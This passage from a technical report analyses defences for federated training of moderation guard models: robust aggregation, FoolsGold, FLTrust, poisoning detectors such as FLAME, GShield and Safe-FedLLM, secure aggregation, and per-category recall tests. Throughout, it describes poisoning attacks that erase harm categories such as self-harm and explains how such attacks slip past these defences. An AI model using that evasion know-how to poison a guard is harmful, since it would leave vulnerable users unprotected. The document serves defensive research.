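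Experiments confirm that robust rules can harm a model even when no client is attacking it. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) compared them on CIFAR-10 with uneven data and no attackers. When clients sent an update after every training step, Krum and the median scored little better than the 10 percent expected from guessing, while the mean and the trimmed mean reached about 80 percent. The one-parameter example doesn't predict such a wide gap between the median and the trimmed mean, so it is a poor guide to choosing between them. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that the median and Krum can miss the best model on some simple problems even when all clients are honest, no matter how many there are. It advises caution with imbalanced data and language tasks, and federated moderation involves both.

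### Guessing the number of attackers

The trimmed mean and Krum need a value for $b$, but the server doesn't know how many clients are hostile. Suppose only one of the ten clients attacks, so the values are two of +1, seven of 0 and one of −1. The mean is 0.1. Cutting one value at each end raises the result to 0.125, a small improvement. Cutting two at each end gives 0, so the model learns nothing about the category.

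Guessing too low a number of attackers is more dangerous. If two attackers send −100 and the server cuts only one value at each end, the other −100 stays in and the result is about −12. Norm clipping would limit this damage, which is one reason to combine it with trimming.

Chen, Zhang and Huang turned this trade-off into a theorem. If the true number of attackers is $f$ and the server assumes fewer, the error can be arbitrarily large. If it assumes $b \geq f$, the constant $\kappa$ in the definition above cannot be smaller than

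$$\frac{b}{K - f - b}$$

and they construct a rule that comes within a constant factor of this limit. For ten clients the limit takes these values:

| Assumed attackers | No actual attacker | One actual attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The example without attackers exactly reaches this limit. The squared error of the robust rules is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the variance of the values is 0.16, which gives a ratio of 0.25. A category known only to two specialists is therefore a worst case for a server that guards against two attackers.

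Chen, Zhang and Huang recommend never underestimating the number of attackers, but otherwise keeping the estimate as close to the true number as possible. Their analysis concerns attacks that degrade the whole model. An operator who cares about rare categories has another reason to avoid setting $b$ too high, because each increase puts categories with few specialists at risk. In a federation of ten organisations with one crisis line, even $b = 1$ may be too high.

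### Distrusting updates that look alike

Fung and colleagues took a different approach, aimed at sybils, which are several clients controlled by one attacker. Their first experiment amounts to category erasure. Ten honest clients each held images of a single handwritten digit, the sybils held images of ones labelled as sevens, and the server used plain averaging.

| Sybils | Accuracy on ones | Accuracy on other digits |
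|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 90.2% |
| One | 60.7% | 89.4% |
| Two | 0.0% | 88.8% |

The balance formula fits these results well. With one honest client and one sybil, the fitted probability is 0.5, and the model classifies inconsistently. With one honest client and two sybils, the probability drops to 0.33, and the model misses every example of the targeted harm.

Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that sybils with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients do. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds to get a history $H_k$, and measures the angle between every two histories by cosine similarity:

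$$s_{ki} = \frac{H_k \cdot H_i}{\lVert H_k \rVert \, \lVert H_i \rVert}$$

The comparison emphasises the parameters that matter most for the model's output. A client's weight then falls as its highest similarity to any other client rises, roughly as

$$v_k = 1 - \max_{i \neq k} s_{ki}$$

According to *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), a "pardoning" step reduces the number of honest clients whose weights are lowered by mistake. Finally, the server rescales the weights so that the highest is 1, on the assumption that at least one client is honest.

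FoolsGold doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers, but it needs at least one honest client with examples of every class. The server must also see each client's update, so FoolsGold can't be used with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold mitigated label flipping and backdoors on four datasets, one of them Amazon reviews, and did better than Multi-Krum.

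In a small federation of organisations, though, similarity is often a misleading sign of an attack. A single hostile member has no accomplice sending similar updates, so FoolsGold has no basis for reducing its weight, and one sybil was enough to make the model misread more than a third of the 1s. Two honest crisis lines may hold very similar texts and send similar updates. In the ten-client example, the two specialists agree on that parameter as closely as the two attackers do.

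### Comparing updates with clean data

FLTrust gives the server a point of view of its own. The server keeps a small set of examples with labels it trusts, called the root dataset, and trains the current model on it in every round to obtain a reference update $\Delta_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

$$t_k = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

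The server also rescales every update to the length of the reference and takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{\sum_k t_k} \sum_k t_k\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\, \Delta_k$$

Because the method rescales updates, attackers gain nothing by enlarging theirs. It doesn't require a limit on the number of attackers, since even a hostile majority can't override the reference, but its protection depends on the root dataset.

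If the parameter in the ten-client example were the only one and the root dataset covered self-harm, the reference would be positive, so the specialists would get full trust and the attackers none. In a real model, the score compares millions of parameters at once. Jebreel and colleagues' honest and poisoned updates were 0.41 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.99997. A reference close to one would be almost as close to the other, so FLTrust would give the two almost the same weight. An honest specialist, whose data differs from the server's general sample, could easily score lower than an attacker with mostly ordinary data.

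A root dataset without examples of self-harm makes this worse, because the reference then contains no correct information about the category. The dataset would need enough clean examples of each category in the policy to affect the direction of the reference.

Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that trusted data helps against model poisoning, but object that using it breaks a basic principle of federated learning, that the server stores no client data. The objection seems weaker for moderation, because a consortium could write its own examples, buy them or take them from public datasets without using anyone's private conversations. However, these examples may not resemble what the members see.

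### Comparisons under attack

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that compared these rules under an attack on one harm category in a text classifier and reported recall for each category. The available results cover parts of this comparison.

In *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, Nayak (2024) gives figures for a minority class. Twenty simulated institutions with uneven data trained a classifier on synthetic records that imitate fraud detection, about 30 percent of them in the minority class. Five clients reversed their honest updates and doubled them.

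| Training | Accuracy | F1, minority class |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attack | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Mean, attack | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Trimmed mean, attack | 0.767 | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with clipping and privacy noise, attack | 0.651 | 0.119 |

The trimmed mean recovered much of the accuracy but only about half of the F1. Nayak doesn't give the trimmed mean's F1 without an attack, so some of the remaining loss may come from trimming itself. The last row shows a risk for federations that add noise to protect privacy, as Leonidou and colleagues did, because noise disturbs the ordering of values that trimming depends on. The study is small, its attack was untargeted, and a class with 30 percent of the data isn't rare.

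*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies attackers who can only change labels. Its attack picks the label flips that do the most damage under plain averaging, and the same flips also worked against the median and the trimmed mean. Data poisoners can therefore get past these rules without tampering with updates, at least when they want to harm the model in general.

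Model poisoners can also evade robust aggregation. Mouri and colleagues' untargeted attack, in which hostile clients neither communicate with each other nor know the aggregation rule, got past five robust aggregation rules and three other defences. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* attributes such failures to updates that look statistically or geometrically plausible but still bias the result. Label flipping produces plausible updates without special effort because they come from ordinary training.

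### Equal weight for every domain

Rare categories might do better if the server gave them more weight instead of trimming outliers. FGLGuard, the guard for groups of agents, does this by domain. In Yu and colleagues' formula, the weight of client $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{D} \cdot \frac{N_k}{\sum_{i \in C_{d(k)}} N_i}$$

Here $D$ is the number of domains, $C_{d(k)}$ is the set of clients in client $k$'s domain, and $N_k$ is the size of the client's data. Each domain has a total weight of $1/D$, which its clients share in proportion to the size of their data, so adding data or splitting one client into several cannot increase a domain's influence.

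Yu and colleagues compared this with weighting by size alone, using eight clients in four domains. The figures are AUROC.

| Domain | Weight by size | Equal weight per domain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.704 | 0.673 | −0.031 |
| R-Judge | 0.713 | 0.797 | +0.084 |
| AgentDojo | 0.519 | 0.589 | +0.070 |

The two smaller domains gained more than the largest lost. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the paper's supplement describes size as the number of agents in a client's training runs and gives every domain exactly 1,000, in which case both methods should produce the same weights. If the researchers had counted runs instead, Agent-SafetyBench would have had 38 percent of the weight and AgentDojo 12 percent, which would fit their results. But R-Judge scored worse even though its share would have been 30 percent, more than an equal quarter.

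None of the eight clients was hostile, but an attacker could exploit the formula. If it were the only client in one of four domains, it would have a quarter of the total weight, compared with an eighth if all eight clients were weighted equally. An honest client with the same amount of data in that domain would halve the attacker's share, but the attacker could raise it again by overstating how much data it had. If it reported nine times as much as the honest client, it would have 22.5 percent of the total weight.

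Whether domain weighting protects a harm category depends on which domain the attacker is in. Suppose crisis services hold 2,000 examples, including 400 self-harm texts correctly labelled harmful, and general platforms hold 8,000, including 600 self-harm texts that an attacker has labelled safe. With FedAvg, the guard's fitted probability that a self-harm text is harmful is 400/1,000, or 0.40, so it misses the category at a threshold of 0.5. If each domain gets half the weight, one example from the crisis services counts as much as four from the platforms. The probability rises to 0.73, and the guard flags the texts.

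If the attacker joins as a crisis service, its examples get the same extra weight as those from honest crisis services, and the probability falls back to 0.40. Someone therefore has to check that members belong in the domain they claim, because the formula can't detect a false claim.

### Combining answers instead of parameters

The organisations could also keep separate models and combine only their answers. In *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025), the server sends each input to all clients, and each client returns a probability for every class. The server averages the probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. A moderation service using this method would have to send users' texts to every organisation, which may defeat the privacy purpose of the federation.

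Probabilities leave less room for extreme values than raw scores do because they must lie between 0 and 1. *FedRAD* (2021) illustrates the danger of raw scores with ten invented values whose mean and median are both 3. When an attacker replaces one value of 5 with 1,005, the mean rises to 103 and the median stays at 3. If clients must send probabilities, one attacker among ten clients can shift the mean by at most 0.1.

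Dhasade and colleagues apply the trimmed mean to the probabilities as further protection. They show that this is not always enough, because a small error can change the winning class. If the honest average is 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for three classes, a result of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 is very close to it and still gives a different answer. Their main theorem says that the trimmed mean of $n$ clients' answers, up to $f$ of them corrupted, picks the same class as the uncorrupted average whenever the gap between the top two classes is at least

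$$2\sigma_x\left(\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}} + \frac{\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f}\right)$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the clients' honest probabilities for the class they disagree on most. With ten clients, the gap must be about 2.6 times this standard deviation for one corrupted answer and 4.7 times for two.

This guarantee is useful for a category that every member's model has learned. If all ten honest models would give a text a probability of harm between 0.8 and 0.9, the standard deviation is at most 0.05 and the gap is at least 0.6, so two corrupted answers cannot change the verdict.

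Rare categories are again a problem. Suppose two specialist models give a text about self-harm a probability of 0.9, and the other eight, which never trained on such texts, give it 0.1. The average is 0.26, so the verdict is "safe" even without an attacker. The theorem doesn't rule out this error because it only guarantees agreement with the honest average, which is wrong here.

Dhasade and colleagues also trained a small neural network to combine the clients' answers. They included corrupted answers in its training examples and trimmed extreme values when using it. They tested it with 17 clients, four of them corrupted, and report the lowest accuracy under five attacks. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes, the two protections together raised accuracy from 47.4 to 68.0 percent. On AG-News, which contains news articles sorted by topic, the gain was only from 76.4 to 77.5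 percent, which is within the reported variation. The network's output doesn't depend on which client gave which answer, so it can't learn that one of them is the specialist for self-harm. At best it could learn to give weight to two confident warnings among eight denials, but two hostile clients could produce the same pattern to make the guard block harmless posts.

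## Detecting suspicious updates

Robust aggregation rules apply one formula to every client. A detector instead tries to work out which clients are hostile, so that the server can leave them out or reduce their weight. Most detectors repeat the same procedure in every round:

1. The server extracts some features from each update, such as the changes to the model's output layer.
2. It compares them with a model of normal updates, which it builds from the other clients, from earlier rounds or from labelled examples.
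3. It gives each client a score for how far its features depart from normal.
4. It excludes clients with bad scores or lowers their weight, and averages the rest.

The table compares five detectors. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues published FLAME, a defence against backdoors, in 2022. Tao and colleagues built the Safe-FedLLM defence after their attacks on chatbots.

| Detector | Features | What counts as normal | Treatment of suspicious clients |
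|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues | Output-layer parameters for one suspected class | The majority of updates | Exclusion |
| Jebreel and colleagues | Output-layer gradients for two suspected classes | The larger, looser group | Exclusion |
| FLAME | Whole update | A group with more than half the clients | Exclusion, then clipping and noise for the rest |
| GShield | Output-layer gradients | Similarity between clients in early rounds | Exclusion |
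| Safe-FedLLM | LoRA matrices in the model's first layer | Labelled examples of honest updates | Lower weight |

### Reading the output layer

Tolpegin and colleagues' detector uses only the output-layer parameters for the class the server suspects is under attack. The server records how each client changes these parameters over many rounds. It then uses principal component analysis to reduce each update to two numbers, which give its position along the two directions in which the updates differ most. If hostile clients all push the parameters in the same direction, their updates form a separate group when these numbers are plotted.

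Jebreel and colleagues point out that the server has to know which class is under attack or test every class. For a moderation model with 13 harm categories, the server would need to run 13 tests. If each test independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest client, that client would have a 49 percent chance of failing at least one.

Jebreel and colleagues' own detector finds the suspected classes automatically. False and true labels keep contradicting each other on the attacked class, so the gradients for that class and for the false label stay large while the others shrink. The server adds up the size of the gradients across clients and picks the two classes with the largest totals. It then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the clients into two groups by their gradients for those two classes. For each group $C$ out of $K$ clients it computes

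$$q_C = \frac{|C|}{K} \cdot \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \max_{j \in C} \theta_{ij}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of clients in the group and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the gradients of clients $i$ and $j$. A small group whose members closely agree gets a low value, and the server excludes the group with the lower one.

The table shows how much accuracy on the attacked class varied (standard deviation divided by mean) when 40 percent of the clients holding that class were hostile. Lower values are better.

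| Data | Plain average, no attack | Plain average | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | Jebreel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even split | 0.13 | 0.26 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven split | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Handwritten digits, one digit per client | 0.27 | 0.77 | No accuracy | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Film reviews | 0.10 | 0.35 | No accuracy | 0.09 | 0.09 |

"No accuracy" means that the model recognised nothing in the attacked class in any round. The detector kept accuracy on the class almost as stable as in training without an attack. This was also true for a large image model, where comparing whole updates had failed to separate honest from hostile clients.

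Attacks designed to resemble honest updates have defeated detectors that rely on distances between updates. The best response is to examine the output parameters for the targeted harm class and the class the attacker wants it mistaken for, because the attack has to change them. A client that changes them less to avoid detection also weakens its attack.

The reply works less well for a guard that has only one output for "harmful". If the federation trains only LoRA matrices inside the model, the original output layer stays fixed, so the updates contain no gradients for it.

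The detector also excludes clients when all of them are honest, because k-means always produces two groups and the server always drops one. This does little harm when the data is evenly spread, since the remaining clients hold the same classes. But suppose two crisis lines send gradients 10 degrees apart, while each of eight other organisations sends a gradient 60 degrees from the farthest one in their group. The crisis lines get a value of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the others get 0.8 × 60 = 48, so the server drops the crisis lines. A group with only one client always gets a value of 0.

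For clients that each hold a single class, Jebreel and colleagues replace k-means with HDBSCAN, which groups updates that lie close together and leaves isolated ones ungrouped. If two groups have their largest gradients at the same output, the server excludes the smaller one. It also excludes every ungrouped client to catch lone attackers, but this would also exclude a crisis line if it were the only one taking part. The experiment with digits couldn't reveal this problem because ten clients held each digit.

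### Learning what is normal

FLAME also uses HDBSCAN, but it compares whole updates by the angle between them and accepts only a group with more than half the clients. It can therefore keep a specialist client only if that client's update resembles those of most other clients. FLAME then shortens longer updates in the accepted group to the median length of all updates and adds random noise to the average to remove any remaining trace of a backdoor.

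GShield, from Sameera and colleagues, learns what is normal over time. It starts with a safe phase, in which it assumes that no client is hostile. In each round of this phase the server splits the clients into two groups according to how similar their output-layer gradients are, and keeps the dominant group. From that group it records the mean similarity $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. After the safe phase, it computes a similarity score $s_k$ for each client and excludes the client if

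$$\frac{|s_k - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

exceeds a fixed threshold.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with 50 clients, half of them training in each round, on moderately uneven data. Hostile clients joined only after the safe phase. The table shows recall for the attacked class, in percent, when 25 percent of clients were hostile and the safe phase lasted five rounds.

| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
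|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures (FashionMNIST) | 80.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 86.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 97.9 |
| Network traffic (CIC-Darknet2020) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| Network traffic (CSE-CIC-IDS2018) | 54.0 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 83.7 |

On CIC-Darknet2020, the four other defences still had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.72 while missing practically the whole attacked class. GShield scored 0.88.

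GShield did best on every dataset in this comparison, but the size of its lead is uncertain. In the paper's text, the near-zero results are attributed to the other traffic dataset. FLAME's recall on CIC-Darknet2020 rose from 36 percent when 5 percent of clients were hostile to 75 percent when 10 percent were. More attackers should do more harm, so chance probably had a large effect. A longer safe phase didn't reliably help. With 25 percent of clients hostile, GShield's recall on the same dataset was 76.8 percent after five safe rounds and 62.3 percent after 15.

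A consortium could arrange a safe phase by starting with vetted members, but a hostile founding member would then help define what is normal. An honest crisis line that joined later might look abnormal because no founding member held similar texts. A crisis line among the founders could also be excluded, since GShield discards the smaller group as "low-quality" even in rounds when all members are presumed honest.

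### Safe-FedLLM's classifier

Tao and colleagues gave their detector examples of hostile updates to learn from. Before the federation starts, the server simulates federated training with half the clients hostile and saves the LoRA changes from the first ten rounds, labelled honest or hostile. The detector uses only the $B$ matrices in the first layer of the language model. It joins their changes into one long vector $x$, scales it to length 1 and computes

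$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot x/\lVert x \rVert + c)}}$$

where the simulation determines $a$ and $c$, and $s$ is the estimated probability that the client is hostile. This is logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Tao and colleagues call it a probe, and it doesn't change once the real federation begins.

Three versions of the defence turn the probe's output into a weight between 0 and 1 for each client:

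- **Step-Level** applies the probe after each of a client's ten local training steps. It counts a step as hostile if $s$ is at least 0.8, and the client's weight is roughly the share of its steps that passed, with older rounds counting less.
- **Client-Level** applies the probe once, to the finished update, and averages the resulting weights over the rounds in which the client took part. By the paper's formula, a score of 0 gives a weight of 0.99 and a score of 1 gives 0.13, so no client loses its influence entirely.
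- **Shadow-Level** makes each client train a second set of LoRA matrices that the server uses only for detection. If the probe flags a share $\rho$ of the steps in this extra training, the client's weight is $(1-\rho)^7$. One flagged step in ten lowers the weight to 0.48, and five in ten lower it to 0.008.

The server multiplies each client's usual FedAvg weight by this number and rescales the results to add up to one. If the average weight in a round is below 0.2, the server skips the round and keeps the old model.

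As the shared model changes during training, honest updates look less like the probe's examples. Shadow-Level addresses this with extra matrices that do not depend on the shared model, so its updates stay comparable. The other two versions instead fix each client's weight after round 20 of 100. An honest client that the probe misjudged early therefore stays at a low weight for the remaining 80 rounds, and a client compromised after round 20 keeps its high weight.

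The next table shows how often the judge model, MD-Judge, rated replies to harmful requests as safe. The shared model was Llama3.1-8B, with honest data from LMSYS-Chat and hostile data from BeaverTails. Without an attack, MD-Judge rated 75.8% of the replies safe.

| Hostile clients in ten | Plain FedAvg | Step-Level | Client-Level | Shadow-Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20.8 | 70.2 | 76.9 | 77.3 |
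| Three | 14.8 | 76.4 | 66.0 | 77.1 |
| Four | 7.3 | 70.4 | 56.9 | 75.0 |
| Five | 7.7 | 67.7 | 74.4 | 75.4 |

Shadow-Level restored the score almost completely at every share. It added only five minutes to the usual training time of 2 hours 35 minutes, but it doubled graphics memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 GB.

Finding the hostile clients does not always restore the model. In a test with five hostile clients, using WildChat as the honest data and MaliciousGen as the hostile data, Shadow-Level flagged every hostile training step and no honest one. The model still scored only 36.7, compared with 52.7 for ten honest clients, probably because five honest clients supplied too few examples of refusals. A moderation model could likewise lose recall if the excluded clients had also contributed correct labels.

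Tao and colleagues also compared their defence with existing rules on the same two datasets as in the table above, with three in ten clients hostile.

| Defence | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FedAvg | 14.8 | 44.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4 | 43.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6 | 59.0 |
| FoolsGold | 18.1 | 61.0 |
| Step-Level | 76.4 | 58.5 |
| Client-Level | 66.0 | 56.7 |
| Shadow-Level | 77.1 | 96.9 |

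FLAME scored 18.5 with Llama. Only the Shadow-Level version of Safe-FedLLM did well on both models. With Qwen, the other two versions did slightly worse than FoolsGold. The comparison favours Safe-FedLLM, because it was the only defence trained on labelled examples of the attack.

### Attack data unlike the training examples

The probe's training examples came from the same datasets as the attacks in the tests. Tao and colleagues removed the individual samples that the test clients would use, but they report no test with hostile data from a source not used to train the probe, so its accuracy on unfamiliar attacks is unknown.

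The honest and hostile clients also drew on different collections, which differ in style, length and topic as well as in safety. The probe could therefore separate their updates partly by recognising the collection. Adding honest clients whose data pairs the attackers' harmful requests with refusals would test this. If the probe flagged those clients too, it would have learned to detect the topic rather than the attack.

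This matters more for a guard than for a chatbot. A client that mislabels messages about self-harm and a crisis line that labels them correctly can hold nearly identical texts, so a probe could tell them apart only by the effect of the labels. The server would have to prepare by simulating both kinds of client for every harm category, which requires correctly labelled examples of each.

Tao and colleagues name two further limits. A probe may not transfer to another language model, and clients must start from the same random LoRA matrices that the simulation used. The second limit arises because the gradient for $B$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix multiplied by the transpose of $A$, so different random values in $A$ produce a different pattern in $B$ from the same data. In a federation of ten organisations, the server can send everyone the same starting matrices. Shadow-Level also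 assumes that clients train both sets of matrices on the same data, so it suits data poisoning better than model poisoning.

### Why an honest specialist looks like an attacker

A detector can easily confuse specialists with hostile clients, as the earlier example with 50 clients shows. Each of the four specialists has 100 self-harm texts, and each of the five hostile clients has 200. If the guard gives these texts a probability $p$ of being harmful, each specialist pulls the score up with a strength of $100(1-p)$, and each hostile client pulls it down with a strength of $200p$.

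| Guard's probability for self-harm texts | Pull of each specialist | Pull of each hostile client |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 180 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.29 | 71 | 57 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 20 |

The remaining clients exert no pull on these texts, so a detector that measures distance from the majority singles out the clients with the largest pull in either direction. When an attack begins on a guard that already recognises self-harm, the hostile clients stand out clearly. Once the attack has succeeded and the probability has settled at 0.29, the honest specialists stand out more. The two groups then have equal total pull, but there are fewer specialists, so each has a stronger pull than a hostile client.

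The last row describes a guard that has not yet learned the category. The specialists' updates correct a large error, while the hostile clients' updates mostly reinforce its existing behavior. A detector would therefore be most likely to exclude the specialists when the guard most needed their updates.

The server still can't tell from the disagreement alone which side is right. Jebreel and colleagues state a similar limit for their detector. Unless each client holds only one class, they assume that at most half of the clients with examples of the attacked class are hostile. Here, five of those nine clients are hostile. The server would need correctly labelled examples to decide which side is right.

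### Five attackers among 100 clients

Even an accurate detector excludes many honest clients when attackers are rare. If a share $\pi$ of clients is hostile, and the detector flags a share $t$ of hostile clients and a share $f$ of honest ones, then the proportion of flagged clients that are hostile is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose five clients in 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest clients. On average it removes 4.5 attackers and 4.75 honest clients, so just under half of the clients it removes are hostile. To raise that proportion to 90 percent while catching the same number of attackers, it could wrongly flag only about 0.5 percent of honest clients.

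The effect on a harm category depends on which honest clients the server removes. The table adds ordinary clients to the four specialists and five hostile clients from the earlier example, for a total of 100 clients. It uses the average number of examples left after detection.

| Situation | Correct self-harm labels | False self-harm labels | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 400 | 1,000 | 0.29 |
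| Detector, false alarms spread at random | 380 | 100 | 0.79 |
| Detector, false alarms include all four specialists | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The same detector, no attackers | 0 | 0 | No examples |

The detector keeps the guard able to catch the category if false alarms are random. But if they fall on the specialists, the guard ends up worse than with no detector, even though the server removed 90 percent of the attackers. The last row shows that a detector can do this damage without an attack, because the server has excluded every client that could teach the guard about self-harm.

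Reducing a client's weight is less drastic than excluding it. If Tao and colleagues' Client-Level version gave all the hostile clients and all the specialists its minimum weight of 0.13, the balance of influence between the two groups would not change, and the fitted probability would remain 0.29. If it gave the minimum weight only to the hostile clients, the probability would rise to about 0.75, and the category would recover even though the attackers kept some of their weight.

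In a test by Tao and colleagues with two hostile clients in ten and data from LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, Client-Level caught every hostile update but also flagged 13 percent of honest ones. The published rates are consistent with 60 updates, three in each of the first 20 rounds, with 14 hostile updates and six false alarms among the other 46. At the same rates, in a federation of 100 clients with five attackers, Client-Level would flag about 12 honest clients along with the five attackers. Shadow-Level had no false alarms in that setting and flagged at most 0.6 percent of honest steps in any other. However, all the honest clients in each run drew on one collection of conversations, so none of them was a specialist.

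Even in a small federation with ten honest organisations, a detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a 40 percent chance of flagging at least one of them each round, if false alarms are independent. If the server excludes a flagged client only for that round, an honest member misses about five rounds in 100. If the server expels a member after one alarm, an honest member has less than a 1 percent chance of remaining after 100 rounds. A specialist organisation's alarms are unlikely to be independent, because the same unusual data causes them each time.

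### Secure aggregation hides what detectors need

Like FoolsGold, all five detectors need to see at least part of each client's update, so they conflict with secure aggregation. In a common form of it, every pair of clients $k$ and $j$, with $k < j$, agrees on a random mask $r_{kj}$ of the same size as an update. Client $k$ adds the mask and client $j$ subtracts it, so the server receives from client $k$

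$$y_k = \Delta_k + \sum_{j>k} r_{kj} - \sum_{j<k} r_{jk}$$

Each $y_k$ looks random. When the server adds up all the values, the masks cancel and leave the sum of the updates. The server can compute the plain average but can't tell who contributed what. The Safe-FedLLM paper also uses "secure aggregation", but for its weighting by probe scores, which requires the server to see individual updates.

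Hiding updates helps protect privacy, because updates reveal something about private data. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that the server can use the signs of a client's output-layer gradients to tell which classes the client holds. This information helps their detector choose a clustering method, but in a moderation federation it could reveal that an organisation has begun to receive a particular kind of harmful message.

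One compromise is to apply secure aggregation to small groups, so that the server sees each group's sum and can reject suspicious ones. Rejecting a group also discards its honest members' updates. If the server randomly divides 50 clients, five of them hostile, into ten groups of five, an average of 4.2 groups contain an attacker. A perfect detector would reject those groups, excluding about 16 honest clients along with the five hostile ones. Each specialist would have a 36 percent chance of being in a rejected group. Drawing new groups every round would spread the exclusions over time, but each attacker's effect would still be harder to detect because the group's sum includes four other updates.

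Clients can instead attach a cryptographic proof that the norm of their hidden update is within a set limit. This lets the server enforce norm clipping without seeing the update, but clipping does little to stop poisoning through false labels.

A third approach splits each update into random shares and sends them to two servers, which together compute the distances between updates without either server seeing a complete update. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that works this way. The detector still works, but it requires more computation and two operators that do not collude. Safe-FedLLM's probe might need less computation under this approach than a clustering method, because it computes only one weighted sum per update rather than comparing every pair of clients.

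## Testing each category, filtering data and repairing the model

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but the server still receives the combined model. It can test every new version on its own set of harmful texts, sorted by category, and measure recall for each. The result doesn't depend on what any client claims about its data.

### The size of a category test

Recall on a small set of items varies by chance. If a guard's true recall in a category is $R$ and the test has $n$ harmful items in that category, the standard error of the measured recall is

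$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

When recall is normally 0.90, its standard error is about 0.04 with 50 test items and about 0.09 with ten. With 50 items, a fall to 0.60 is seven standard errors. With ten, the same fall means the guard catches about six items instead of nine, which is harder to tell from chance.

Suppose the server raises an alarm when the guard misses a set number of items in a category. The false-alarm columns are calculated for a guard whose recall is still 0.90 in every category.

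| Items per category | Misses that trigger an alarm | False alarm in a given category | At least one false alarm in 13 categories | Chance of detecting a fall to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 15% | 62% |
| 20 | 6 | 1.1% | 14% | 87% |
| 50 | 13 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 99% |

Fifty items for each of 13 categories makes 650, which take little computing time to run. Noh and Baek (2025), in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, report that Llama Guard 3 processed 1,000 examples in about a minute on one graphics processor. Writing and labelling the items takes more work. Detecting smaller falls also requires more items per category. With 50, the rule in the table would detect a fall to 0.80 only 19 percent of the time. With 200, the standard error is 0.02 and the same fall would be easy to detect.

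The test also needs harmless items, because a guard that flags everything has perfect recall. Some of them should resemble the harmful ones, such as messages about grief alongside messages about self-harm.

The server needs to set a minimum recall for each category, because comparing each version with the one before can miss an attacker who takes part from the first round. In that case the guard may never learn the category, so there would be no drop in recall to detect. The minimum could be the recall of a guard that someone else trained centrally.

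### Harms outside the test set

A category test can miss damage to a narrow subtopic. Suppose three of the 50 fraud items concern fake invoices, and the guard starts missing all three. Measured recall for fraud falls from 0.90 to about 0.85, and the rule above would raise an alarm less than 2 percent of the time. Al Mamun and colleagues needed fewer poisoned examples for narrow topics than for broad ones, so an attacker may well prefer a narrow topic.

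Ordinary test items also miss backdoors and any harm that appeared after the server wrote them, such as a new type of scam.

A guard can do well on the server's test items and badly on the texts that members receive. Noh and Baek ran Llama Guard 3 on 20,000 answers to sensitive questions, 30 percent of them harmful, and it recognised only 0.5 percent of the harmful ones. Its accuracy was still 70.1 percent, because most of the answers were acceptable. Specialist organisations could write realistic test messages for their own category, but someone else would have to check the labels in case the specialist is the attacker. The server should also keep the test items secret, or an attacker could concentrate on whatever the items don't cover.

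### Scores that clients report themselves

A crisis line could test the guard on real messages that the server may never hold, and report only the results. *Federated LLM Guardrails Benchmarking*, an app by the developer aramasethu for the open-source federated learning framework Flower, works this way. According to its description, clients in healthcare, finance and law run safety checks on their own prompts and send the server accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the counts of hits and misses, while the prompts stay private. Each client uses only 20 prompts by default, so even an honest client's figures are rough.

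The description doesn't cover dishonest clients, and a hostile client can report any numbers. If a crisis line reports that the guard caught 6 of 20 self-harm messages and a hostile client claims 95 of 100, the pooled recall is 0.84. The hostile client may not even need to invent its results, because if its test items carry the same false labels as its training data, a guard that passes them as safe is scored as correct. FGLGuard has a similar weakness, because the server sets its final threshold from scores and labels that the clients supply.

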